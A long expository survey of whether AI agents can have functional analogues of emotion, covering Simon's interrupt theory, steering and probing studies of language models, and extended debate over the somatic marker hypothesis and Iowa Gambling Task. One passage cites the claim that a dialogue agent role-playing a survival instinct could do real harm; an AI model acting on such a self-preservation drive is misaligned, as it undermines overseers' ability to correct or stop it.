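# Whether AI agents can have functional analogues of emotion that bias their decisions

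## What would count as a functional analogue of emotion

A functional analogue of emotion is a state inside an artificial agent that plays the same causal role as an emotion in a person or an animal. The agent can be anything artificial that takes in observations and selects actions, such as a robot, a simulated creature or a language model that uses tools. It can have such a state whether or not it feels anything. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about what purpose these states would serve, and in 2026 several research groups claimed to have found candidates inside language models.

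Gilg and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to estimate how strongly it favoured each one. They then searched the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input, for a direction that tracked those strengths. Adding that direction to the activations, a technique called steering, could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of this and three similar studies, the philosopher Williams (2026) considers the result the best evidence so far of an internal value signal that drives a language model's choices. Whether that signal has much in common with an emotion depends on what emotions do.

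### The vocabulary of affect

Affect covers states that are good or bad for their bearer and more or less intense, whether or not the bearer feels them. An emotion is an episode of affect set off by an evaluation of a situation, and it changes attention, readiness to act and choice together. A mood lasts longer and often has no obvious object (a person can be irritable all morning without being angry at anyone). A feeling is the conscious experience of any of these.

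Psychologists often describe an affective state by its valence, which is how good or bad it is, and its arousal, which is how intense it is. Joy and rage are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while annoyance and fury differ mainly in arousal. These two measures leave out a good deal. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and similarly intense, yet Lerner and Keltner (2001), in a study that Williams cites, found that fearful people made pessimistic judgements and angry people made optimistic ones. Valence alone will therefore not always predict which way an emotion biases a choice.

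Researchers have long disagreed about how feeling relates to the other parts of emotion. William James held in 1884, in the usual paraphrase, that we feel afraid because we run from the bear. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, propose instead that a stimulus sets off a central brain state, which then causes the behaviour, the bodily changes and (in humans at least) the feeling, all in parallel. On this view, a biologist can study the state in a fruit fly without knowing whether the fly feels anything, much as one can study animal vision without explaining conscious seeing. Researchers who write of "fear-like" or "anxiety-like" states in animals also leave open whether the animals feel anything, as *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains, and Williams does the same for language models.

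Functional emotion can be defined without reference to experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) requires it to have effects, so a pattern that causes nothing would not be an emotion in the cognitive sense.

A decision bias is a tilt towards or away from an option that an internal state causes. Unlike in everyday speech, "bias" here doesn't imply a mistake. A choice is biased if it differs from what the agent would have chosen without the state, and mistaken only if it differs from what the agent ought to have chosen, given its goals and information. For example, Anderson and Adolphs describe an experiment in which honeybees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous odour after researchers shook them vigorously. In a laboratory, where the shaking has nothing to do with the odour, this pessimism may cause a bee to miss a meal. If a predator had just attacked the hive,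 the same bias could be good sense.

### Why an agent might need emotions at all

Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) gave one of the first computational arguments, in reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had complained that human thinking is closely tied to emotion and serves many motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and pursued a single goal.

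Simon assumed that the mind is roughly a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time under a hierarchy of goals. Such a system can serve many needs without any emotion. It can put its goals in a queue, or judge each option by several criteria, as the chess programs of the day did when they weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre and the opponent's mobility. But a queue fails when a need is urgent. An animal that notices a predator while eating, for example, must respond before it finishes its meal if it is to survive.

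Simon's remedy was an interrupt system. It requires a process that runs more or less continuously alongside the current task, notices when something urgent comes up, and can stop that task and start another. Three kinds of need call for interruption: sudden events in the surroundings, bodily shortages such as hunger, and alarming associations from memory, as in anxiety. Simon identified emotion with this mechanism and largely ignored the feelings that go with it.

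Simon's account also explains when emotion helps and when it harms. Most interruptions are useful, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft, drops what he is doing and runs through a drilled sequence of actions. But a stimulus that is both intense and persistent may keep interrupting the response it triggered, disorganizing behaviour. Learning reduces the need for interruption. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but seldom does so after enough practice. Simon expected the signs of emotion to fade along with the interruptions.

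In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) considered the design of a whole mind and argued that emotions arise from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. They proposed that when a motive is satisfied or thwarted, in fact or in imagination, the event can disturb processes that other motives have started. If they are right, a robot with enough motives of its own would be liable to emotions even if nobody installed an emotion module. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) classed this account among the "conflict theories", on which emotions are disturbances that accompany interruptions and clashes among goals.

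These arguments make a good case that a busy agent in an unpredictable world needs some way to be interrupted, but a much weaker one that interruption is enough for emotion. A laptop, for example, interrupts its running program at every keystroke. Nothing in Simon's mechanism has to be good or bad for the system, and he conceded in a footnote that it probably does not cover the intense emotion a person may feel while listening to music. He also said plainly that his subject was human behaviour and that he was not assessing what computers could do.

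### Where to look inside an agent

Engineers and researchers work with four main kinds of internal signal, and the word "internal" fits some of them better than others.

A state variable is a quantity that the agent stores and updates, such as its battery charge or a count of recent failures. A reward is a number that scores an outcome; reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, uses it to adjust the agent's future behaviour. A value estimate is a forecast of the rewards still to come. In its usual form,

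V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where s is the present situation, the r's are successive rewards, E is the average over what may happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The fourth kind is the activation. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's weights, the stored numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed while the network runs.

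The difference between activations and weights matters because affect happens at a particular time. Williams gives the example of a stubbed toe: the pain starts sharply and then fades away, while the belief that stubbing a toe hurts stays in memory throughout. A state variable or a pattern of activation can rise and fall in this way, but weights can at most store a disposition to produce such a pattern.

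### Five conditions and five test cases

An internal state is a reasonable candidate for an analogue of emotion if it meets these conditions:

1. An evaluation of the agent's own situation sets it off.
2. It has valence, and the valence comes in degrees.
3. It outlasts its trigger.
4. It affects several processes at once, for instance attention, memory and readiness to act.
5. Changing it changes the agent's choices.

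Most of these conditions come from Anderson and Adolphs, who list valence, scalability (the state comes in degrees), persistence and generalisation as properties that emotion states share across species. By generalisation they mean that many different stimuli can produce the state, that it carries over into new contexts, and that it has many effects in parallel. Persistence and generalisation distinguish an emotion from a reflex. Repeated puffs of air, for example, leave fruit flies in a lasting state of raised activity. The condition about evaluation comes from appraisal theories of emotion, which hold that an organism keeps checking a stimulus against its context. Anderson and Adolphs discuss those theories without adopting them, because they count behaviour and bodily changes as effects of an emotion, whereas appraisal theorists count them as parts of it.

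Biologists have used the list. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reports that flies moved differently in an open arena after social isolation, sexual deprivation or mechanical shock, and that longer treatment produced larger changes. Most of the treatments came before the test, so the state must have lasted into it.

Any such list is partly a stipulation. *Animal emotion* calls such definitions prescriptive because a researcher picks out key features of human emotion and defines the word by them. Choosing different features would change which animals and machines qualify. Williams asks for more, including some sign that the state belongs to the agent's own point of view and that the agent will act to change the state itself, as a person takes a painkiller for a headache.

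Five familiar cases show how much the conditions exclude.

| Case | Evaluates its own situation | Valence | Outlasts trigger | Several processes | Changes choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chess evaluation function | Yes | Disputed | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Reward signal | No | Yes | No | No | Through learning |
| Sentiment classifier | No | Only the text's | No | No | No |
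| Actor playing anger | No | The character's | Yes | Yes | Within the play |

A thermostat is an easy case to rule out. Its signal, the gap between the measured and set temperatures, does control the device, since warming the sensor by hand keeps the heating off. But the signal disappears when the room reaches the set temperature, and it controls only one switch. Its sign gives only the direction of the correction, since too hot is no better than too cold.

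A chess program chooses its moves using an evaluation function, which gives each position a score that is positive when the program stands better. A simple program keeps no record of earlier scores, so even after losing its queen it scores the next position afresh. A programmer could easily add a running average of recent scores and let it control how long the program searches and how much risk it takes. The amended program arguably meets all five conditions, and people will disagree about whether it has an analogue of emotion or just keeps an extra statistic. Williams gives sceptics an argument that tracking progress towards a goal is different from having a valenced state, at least in humans. A cool-headed player can follow the state of the game with hardly any pleasure or displeasure, and people often become anxious exactly when they get close to what they want. It seems fairest to say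 that the amended program meets the conditions only minimally, and that analogues of emotion come in degrees.

A reward usually comes from outside the agent, which counts against treating it as an analogue of emotion, even though it has a sign and a size. Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to navigate a maze, with rewards for some tiles and penalties for others. As Williams points out, the training reward in that experiment updated the model's weights directly, and the model did not need to represent it. The designer evaluated the tiles, and the reward changed only the model's later choices. The case is disputed when an agent computes a reward from its own condition, such as its battery level, or learns an internal stand-in for reward and uses it while acting.

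A sentiment classifier is a program that labels text as positive or negative. Its internal signal has a sign and comes in degrees, but it isn't a functional analogue of emotion, because it describes the text and a negative review is no worse for the classifier than a positive one. Williams similarly distinguishes thinking that a friend is upset from being upset. An analogue is harder to rule out when a similar representation is inside a language model that goes on to act, because the representation may alter what the model does next. This difficulty arises with emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to emotion concepts.

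The actor is the hardest case because many of the processes involved in real anger are active. Stage anger lasts through a scene and shapes the voice, posture and timing together. But it lacks the right cause, since it comes from the script and no one has wronged the actor. Its effects are also limited, as the actor doesn't strike his colleague in earnest or hold a grudge afterwards. Even so, Anderson and Adolphs allow that the most convincing actors recreate the real emotion from memory, in which case they have an emotion with an unusual trigger.

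Language models raise the same question, because much of what they write may be a kind of role-play. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) observed that a dialogue agent that role-plays a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a human under severe threat. Williams accepts that behaviour is often what matters for safety, but argues that attributing an emotion to the model and attributing it to a character lead to different predictions. If anger belongs to a character, changing the character should change the anger. Gilg and colleagues found that the preferences they measured depended on the persona the model had adopted. That fits the role-play reading, though some philosophers reply that the persona itself has the mental states.

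### Why intervention is the better evidence

The simplest way to find out about an agent's state is to ask it. Ren and colleagues (2026) showed language models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier, and the answers were fairly consistent. But asking this assumes that the model can be happy, and Williams suspects that it may prompt the model to play someone who can. A model that has learned from human writing can also talk about happiness without being happy.

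Ren and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical predictor, on the activations of twelve language models. It predicted the models' preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a statistical model they fitted directly to the choices. The activations evidently contain information about the preferences, but a probe can't show whether the language model uses it.

The group also gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and the models tended to use it more in conversations that scored as less happy, though the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others. An aversive state would explain this, but a model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might also end those conversations and report that they made it sad. To separate these explanations, one would hold the conversation fixed, change the internal signal, and see whether the model still used the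 tool. Ren and colleagues did not run this test.

Anderson and Adolphs take their standard of proof from research on the body clock. When geneticists altered the central clock mechanism in fruit flies, many daily rhythms shifted together. When they altered one output of the clock, only that output changed. Anderson and Adolphs regard this coordinated shift as the decisive test of a central state, and the test applies to artificial agents with little adjustment. An experimenter changes the candidate state while keeping the outside situation the same, then checks whether attention, memory and choice all shift. Self-reports and correlations can suggest where to intervene, and intervening is far easier in an artificial network than in a brain.

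An intervention can still mislead. Adding a signal shows that it can drive a choice, but testing whether it ordinarily does requires removing it. A strong artificial push may also put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. When Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction, the model's natural choices stayed essentially the same. Their steering effect appeared in Gemma-3-27B but not in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Williams concludes that they had found at most part of the mechanism by which the model chooses.

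## The somatic marker hypothesis and its evidence

When an injury destroys a whole region of a person's brain, neurologists can study which abilities the patient has lost and which remain, though they can't switch off a single signal as a programmer can in an artificial network. The somatic marker hypothesis began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower and inner part of the frontal lobes. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that these patients decided badly because they could no longer produce somatic markers. A somatic marker is a learned signal, tied to a bodily state or to the brain's representation of one, that marks an option as good or bad.

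### The patients

Damasio (1996) reports in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* that many of the patients had been intelligent, creative and successful before the damage. Afterwards they had trouble planning their working day and the years ahead, and they chose unsuitable friends, partners and activities. They lost money and social standing through their choices, and hurt their families. Yet they scored normally on IQ tests, and their memory, language, attention and logic were intact. In the laboratory they could still recall what they knew about social situations.

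However, they showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Since no other impairment seemed to explain the bad decisions, Damasio reasoned that the emotional impairment must play an important part.

Damasio and his colleagues tested the patients' emotional responses by measuring skin conductance, which rises briefly with slight sweating and is a rough measure of arousal. They showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes responded to the disturbing pictures, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. All three groups responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so the patients' sweat glands and the nerves that control them were working. Damasio had expected this difference because he thinks a startling noise can reach the brain's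 emotional centres without going through the cortex, whereas a complex scene cannot.

The pictures show that the patients' emotional responses were abnormal, but not that this caused their bad decisions, because one injury can damage two largely unrelated abilities.

### How a marker is supposed to work

Suppose a woman once went into business with a friend, and the venture ended in debt and a bitter quarrel. Years later another friend proposes a partnership. Damasio's account of what happens next has three steps.

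In the first step, during the original quarrel, her brain learned to link that kind of situation with her bodily state, meaning the state of her muscles, internal organs and body chemistry. Damasio places this lasting link in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Other parts of the cortex store the facts about the failed business. The brain needs no permanent record of the bodily state itself, because the body can produce it again when needed.

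The new proposal then reactivates both halves of the memory. She recalls the relevant facts and imagines how the partnership might go, and at nearly the same time the stored link triggers the old emotional response through structures such as the amygdala. The response can take two routes. In the body loop, her heart, gut or skin changes, and the brain registers the change. In the as-if body loop, the brain areas that map the body take on the matching pattern directly, without a change in the body itself. Damasio thinks the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that adults probably use the as-if loop more often.

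In the last step, the bodily pattern marks the imagined outcome. The pattern occurs as she imagines the partnership falling apart, and she takes that outcome to be bad. Strictly, the marker attaches to an option together with one of its outcomes, so the same proposal could have a good marker for the early profits and a bad one for the later quarrel.

If she notices any of this, the marker works as an alarm (or, for a good outcome, as an incentive), and she can weigh it along with other considerations. If she doesn't, it can still make her less inclined to accept, for instance by changing the release of dopamine, a chemical that influences activity across much of the brain. Damasio uses the word "bias" only for this unconscious case, but both cases influence the choice, so both count as decision biases.

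Markers serve to reduce the work of deciding. If the woman has six possible partners in mind and can imagine five outcomes with each, she has thirty pairs to compare, most of them uncertain. If markers immediately rule out four of the partners, she has only ten pairs left to weigh properly. Markers come before cost-benefit reasoning and make it manageable, but don't replace it. They also help keep the important possibilities in attention and working memory. Simon's interrupt mechanism makes a system drop one task for a more urgent one, whereas a marker helps it choose among options it is already considering.

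On this account, a patient without markers finds all the options about equally good and has to reason through each one, which is slow and makes poor use of past experience. Damasio adds that random and impulsive choices are a related pattern. This fits what clinicians see, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since both endless deliberation and rashness would support it.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

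Standard tests failed to pick up the patients' problem, so Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues introduced a card game in 1994 that was meant to do so. A player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks of cards, and tries to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a penalty. The player can switch decks at any time but doesn't know the penalties, or that the game stops after 100 cards. The table gives the first ten cards of each deck, using the card-by-card schedule in Chiu and Lin (2007), *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

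| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on each card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties | Five, from $150 to $350 | One of $1,250 | Five of $50 | One of $250 |
| Total gains | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Total penalties | $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 | $250 |
| Net result | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as decks C and D, but lose an average of $25 a card once the penalties are included. Decks C and D gain an average of $25 a card. Someone who drew only from A and B would lose about $2,500 over the game, which is more than the loan.

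Players find it very hard to work out each deck's net result during the game. Damasio reports that even people with excellent memories and high IQs couldn't do it when his group asked them to think aloud and keep track of the penalties. He takes this to mean that players must rely on some sense of which decks are risky.

The first comparison involved 44 healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks and had gradually settled on C and D by about halfway. The patients kept drawing mainly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

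This doesn't yet show that the patients lacked markers, because they might have been unusually greedy for rewards or indifferent to penalties. Damasio and his colleagues therefore tried a version that put the punishments up front and made the rewards unpredictable. The patients still chose the same way, which counts against both explanations. The result fits the idea that they were insensitive to later consequences of any kind, and Damasio thinks the missing markers explain this insensitivity.

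Skin conductance gave more direct evidence. Healthy players' skin conductance began to rise in the few seconds before they drew from a bad deck, and the rise grew as the game went on. They had no comparable response before drawing from a good deck. Patients with ventromedial damage never developed these anticipatory responses, though they responded normally when they lost money. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025) note in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* that patients with amygdala damage respond to neither wins nor losses and also play badly. The amygdala therefore seems to be needed for an emotional response to a loss, and the ventromedial cortex for reproducing that response as a warning before a later choice.

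The most famous result came in 1997, when Bechara and his colleagues interrupted the game to ask players what they knew about it. On average, healthy players began to have a hunch about the decks around the 50th card and could explain which were good and bad around the 80th. Yet their anticipatory responses and their preference for the good decks had apparently begun earlier. Some patients also worked out which decks were bad but still chose them. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) concludes from these results that conscious knowledge of the situation is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing well.

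### How much the players knew

The 1997 experiment relied on two open questions, which asked players to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. A player with a tentative idea might not mention it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked much more specific questions. Their players rated each deck, estimated its average result, how often it lost and by how much, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one.

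Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average results the player had seen so far. They did this because decks A and B give better results early in the game, so it is sensible for a player to prefer them then.

Twenty students answered the new questionnaire, and another twenty answered the original questions. At every point from the 20th card onwards, most of the first group could identify one of the best decks, and they identified these decks more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also justify the choice with estimates of wins and losses. One exception seemed to be choosing at random, and another gave poor numerical estimates but could explain her preference in words. The detailed questions don't seem to have taught people how to play, since the two groups chose the good decks about equally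 often.

Maia and McClelland concluded that nothing in the game requires unconscious markers. They also pointed out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant. This is damaging because that finding made the experiment famous.

The defenders accepted that simply asking people what they know can miss a good deal. But Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis had never depended on ignorance. It concerns whether an emotional signal is present, and the signal may be conscious or unconscious, whatever the player knows about the decks. The 1996 paper bears them out, as it describes conscious alarms as well as hidden biases. They added that Maia and McClelland had tested neither patients nor skin conductance, and that people who know the right choice without making it are just what one would expect if knowledge needs help from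 emotion. (Maia and McClelland suggest that those players may simply have been exploring or taking risks.)

If players sweat at the thought of choosing a deck because they already know it is bad, the skin response may do nothing to guide their choice. Bechara and colleagues ask why, in that case, patients who know which decks are bad don't sweat too. One possible answer comes from Damasio's own description of the ventromedial cortex as the only known frontal source of connections to the brain centres that control the body's automatic responses. Damage there could stop knowledge from producing a skin response, and separately impair choice, even if the skin response never influenced choice.

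### Learning and unlearning deck B

Maia and McClelland had a different explanation for the patients' choices, based on the order of the cards. Deck B has no penalty until its ninth card. After eight cards it has paid $800, compared with $400 from deck D and $250 from deck C. A player who has sensibly learned to like deck B must then unlearn that preference. Psychologists call this ability reversal learning, and some patients with ventromedial damage have trouble with it even in simple tasks.

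Fellows and Farah tested the idea by changing the order of the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. Wright and Rakow (2023) report in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* that the patients then played about as well as healthy people. This seems to be the hardest result for the hypothesis to explain. The new order did not change the long-run payoffs, and the players still faced uncertainty, so patients without markers should have kept losing.

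Bechara and colleagues answer that unlearning also needs a marker, because a person needs some signal to abandon a choice that used to pay, and they regard that signal as emotional. They also note that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. An analysis by Stout and colleagues suggests that the patients rely on the latest outcome instead of the whole history. Many of the patients also do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must repeatedly abandon rules that have stopped working.

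The defenders can also cite a study by Turnbull and colleagues, described by Wright and Rakow, in which people with schizophrenia played the original hundred cards as well as people without it. When the experimenters then changed which decks were good, those with the most severe negative symptoms (such as flat emotion and lack of drive) fell to near chance. People can apparently do well on the standard game despite poor reversal learning, which weakens the claim that the game mainly measures reversal. However, this doesn't explain why a new card order helped the ventromedial patients so much.

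The "stop signal" reply defends the hypothesis, but if whatever makes a person give up a losing choice is by definition a somatic marker, no failure of reversal learning could count against the hypothesis. The reply would be stronger with independent evidence that the signal involves a bodily state, or the brain's map of one, and that blocking it prevents the reversal. When the psychologist Dorothy Bishop asked Damasio in 1996 whether the patients had merely failed to inhibit an earlier habit, he agreed that this was conceivable. He was intrigued that the patients realized they were losing and would go on losing, and that this didn't help them stop.

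Healthy players also favour the profitable decks less reliably than the early reports suggest. Chiu and Lin argue that players care more about how often a deck loses than about its long-run result. Deck B loses only once in ten cards, so many people like it. Deck C has five penalties in its first ten cards, but each is $50 and cancels the $50 gain, so the player breaks even on those cards and never sees a loss. To test their explanation, Chiu and Lin roughly doubled the amounts on the cards so that deck C's losses became visible, but kept the long-run results the same. Forty-eight students played this version twice. They preferred B and D both times, and chose the profitable deck C about as rarely as the losing deck A.

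Other laboratories have found this too. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite a review in which healthy people chose deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies. They also describe a simple model, in which a player stays with a deck after a win and leaves it after a loss, that fitted people's choices better than one well-known model of gradual learning. The Iowa group could reply that when they turned every gain in the game into a loss and every loss into a gain, most healthy players still chose the decks with the better long-run result. These findings make the game a poor measure of foresight in healthy people. They matter less for the comparison with patients, who faced the same decks in the same order and did much worse.

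### What the skin response measures

In 2006, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence published a critical review of the research. They called the hypothesis an elegant account of how emotion influences decisions but found too little evidence to support it. Their most useful point is that the anticipatory skin response has several possible explanations. It might mark a deck as good or bad, as Damasio thinks, but it might also be a response to earlier feedback, a sign of risk, or an emotion that follows the decision.

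These possibilities are difficult to separate because skin conductance measures arousal and is a poor measure of valence. Decks A and B have larger wins and larger losses as well as worse long-run results, so a player might sweat simply because more money is at stake. Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the large wins and losses. As Wright and Rakow recount, the anticipatory response was then higher before the good decks. Damasio and his colleagues replied that markers can be positive, as the theory allows, so a strong response before a good deck may draw the player towards it. But if a rise before either kind of deck can count as a marker, the rise alone can't show whether it pushes the player towards the deck or away from it.

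In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined the results from healthy players. They found only 20 suitable studies, which is surprisingly few for a game psychologists use so widely. Across 15 of them, with 1,147 people, the correlation between anticipatory responses and good performance was .22, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in performance. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who understand the game better may respond more strongly to the bad decks.

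The more important test is whether people respond more before bad decks than good ones, as the hypothesis requires. Simonovic and colleagues could check this in only eight studies, and the combined effect was .10, or about 1% of the variation. One study of 445 people made up two thirds of the weight. Two studies by the same researchers, with 12 people in each, found very large effects (.73 and .77), while the other six found small differences or none. The pattern of results suggested publication bias, meaning that studies with null results had probably gone unpublished.

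The methods were also uneven. About half of the 20 studies changed the game or described it too vaguely, and researchers measured the skin response over different periods before the choice. None of the research teams had calculated in advance how many people they needed to detect an effect. Study quality did not predict the size of the effects, so better methods alone may not settle the question. Simonovic and colleagues considered the evidence doubtful support for the hypothesis. That seems about right for the correlation with performance, and perhaps slightly too favorable for the difference between good and bad decks.

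Wright and Rakow looked for the same response in a simpler game. Players chose between two on-screen machines, winning or losing 10 points each time. One machine always had a 50% chance of winning. The other started at 70% and dropped to 30% after the 40th choice. In a second study, it returned to 70% after the 120th. Because the change came at a fixed point, the researchers could see whether a marker for the newly bad machine appeared as players learned to avoid it.

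Each study had 36 players, and in both, people learned which machine was better and partly adapted when that changed. In the first 40 choices of the first study, higher skin conductance preceded worse choices, as the hypothesis predicts, but this relationship disappeared once Wright and Rakow accounted for how long people had been playing. They found no such relationship after the change, or at any stage of the second study. Even the skin conductance response to outcomes was inconsistent. It was stronger after losses in one study and after wins in the other.

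The hypothesis can be defended here in several ways, some of which Wright and Rakow raise. Their players could see what the other machine would have paid, so they could do well by switching whenever it had done better, without forming an impression of each machine. The wins and losses were equal in size, while a single loss in the Iowa game can be more than twelve times the usual gain. And 36 people are too few to rule out an effect as small as the one in the meta-analysis. The studies show that people can learn and relearn without a detectable skin response, at least in a game this simple. Fernie and Tunney had already found the same in the Iowa game.

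A more basic problem with both the positive and negative results is that skin conductance can only detect the body loop. The as-if loop leaves the body unchanged, and Damasio himself thinks adults probably use it more. When the neuroscientist Barry Everitt asked him whether altering the body's responses would change how people played, he said it should usually make rather little difference. A missing skin response therefore can't refute the hypothesis, and defenders can't fairly treat finding one as a test the hypothesis might have failed. To test the as-if loop, researchers would need to measure or disrupt the brain's map of the body while someone chooses.

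### What survives

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis is that some people with ventromedial damage can say which choice is better and still not make it. Maia and McClelland accept this, and describe why it happens as a fascinating question that has not been fully answered. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (Verweij, Senior and colleagues, 2015) lists the more general idea that emotion contributes to good decisions among the points on which neuroscientists largely agree, with the qualification that emotions limit and bias our choices without necessarily determining them.

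The evidence that unconscious markers guide people before they know anything about which choices are better is much weaker, and building on it would be a mistake. No one has convincingly shown that the skin response causes better choices. Brain damage does remove something that good decisions need, but it removes many functions at once, including part of the ability to unlearn, so studies of it can't show which of them mattered.

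Damasio's mechanism is still worth testing as a design because its requirements are fairly definite. The agent must learn from its own experience to link a kind of situation with a good or bad internal state. That state must return when the agent considers a similar option, before it chooses. The state must then change which options the agent examines or how it ranks them. Blocking the state should make the agent's choices worse while leaving its factual knowledge intact.

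These requirements don't mention the body. A program that only learns a value for each option and prefers the highest would meet several of them, but few people would say it has gut feelings. For Damasio, the difference is the bodily state, or at least the brain's representation of it. Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, thinks it is a mistake to include this bodily step.

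## Whether a somatic marker needs a body

If Rolls is right, an engineer can leave out the bodily step and lose nothing. If Damasio is right, an agent without that step has no somatic markers, however well it chooses. Yet Damasio's own account seems to contain an argument for doing without a body, because the as-if body loop already skips it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In adults, markers often influence choices while the brain bypasses the body.
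2. In those cases, a learned link and the pattern it reactivates do all the work.
3. A system without a body can have a learned link and a pattern that the link reactivates.
4. A system without a body can therefore have somatic markers in the functional sense.

The conclusion follows only if "pattern" means the same thing throughout. In a person, the pattern is in the brain's map of the body, and a program may have no such map.

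### Choosing with less feedback from the body

Damasio himself holds the first premise, though he adds that the brain still uses real bodily changes during development and in unusual situations. Researchers can't easily observe the as-if loop, but they can study people whose brains receive less information from the body than usual. If these people still choose well, good choices don't depend on full bodily feedback at the time.

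People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age, lose the nerves that control automatic responses such as sweating and changes in heart rate. Heims and colleagues report in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) that patients played the Iowa Gambling Task as well as healthy people. The patients also recognised facial expressions and understood social situations normally. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, a result the researchers thought needed confirming.

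Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) describe the card game result more strongly in *The somatic marker hypothesis*. They report that the six patients chose the good decks significantly more often than the healthy players did, so the group's small size can't explain the lack of impairment. They add that brain scans of 15 people with the disease showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions that help represent and regulate the body's state. The as-if loop may therefore have been weaker in these patients too, though a region that has lost some tissue may still work normally.

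Pure autonomic failure changes more than bodily feedback, which complicates the comparison. Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*, found that some patients had problems with speed, attention and planning, perhaps because low blood pressure reduces the brain's blood supply. These problems would probably make people play worse, so they don't explain the good scores.

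Spinal injury interrupts a different route. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, tested people with a complete injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck, which greatly reduces the signals that reach the brain through the spinal cord. They chose cards much as healthy people did and ended with similar amounts of money. However, their brains still received signals through hormones and through nerves outside the cord, including the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs. *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury* (Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues, 2005) likewise describes the link between emotion and bodily arousal as only partly disrupted. People with autonomic failure still have feedback from their muscles.

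Some evidence suggests that signals from the body do help people decide, but none of it is strong. Dunn and colleagues mention 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, nerve damage that reduces these signals, who played slightly worse than healthy people. When they wrote, the Iowa group had published this result only as a conference abstract. They also describe epilepsy patients with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve. These patients moved towards the good decks during the game when the stimulator was secretly on and away from them when it was off, but their overall performance didn't differ. *Influence Factors for Decision-Making Performance of Suicide Attempters and Suicide Ideators* reports a correlation of .55 between healthy players' autonomic responses and their scores (.27 across all the participants). As with the earlier skin conductance studies, the responses may simply reflect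 what the players had learned.

The patient studies support only half of the first premise. They show that people can choose well with much less feedback from the body, but not that a marker guided the choice. The as-if loop may have supplied a marker without that feedback. Or the patients may have relied on conscious knowledge of the decks, which Maia and McClelland found in most healthy players, and not needed a marker.

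Dunn and colleagues think the hypothesis is very hard to disprove, because they doubt that anyone could test it with every bodily route blocked and the as-if loop disabled. Bechara has suggested that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable, which would make the hypothesis easier to test. Dunn and colleagues object that nobody has explained why the choice of loop should depend on uncertainty. If Bechara's rule is correct, people with autonomic failure should play the Iowa game badly, since its outcomes are uncertain by design, unless the bodily signals they still have are enough. The rule therefore makes these patients' results harder to explain.

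Unlike a computer program, these patients had working bodily feedback for decades before their autonomic failure, and Heims and colleagues suggest that what the patients' brains learned in that time may protect them. A program that has never had a body is more like a person born without bodily feedback, and a disease that begins in middle age can't show how such a person would choose.

### The link and the pattern

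The same gap leads to an objection to the second premise. Dunn and colleagues compare the as-if loop to the predictive models the brain uses to control movement. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain predicts where the hand will be before signals from the arm arrive. It learns to do this by moving a real arm and correcting its errors. If the as-if loop works similarly, it depends on a body map shaped by years of real heartbeats, cramps and nausea, and a system without that history would have no map to run the loop on.

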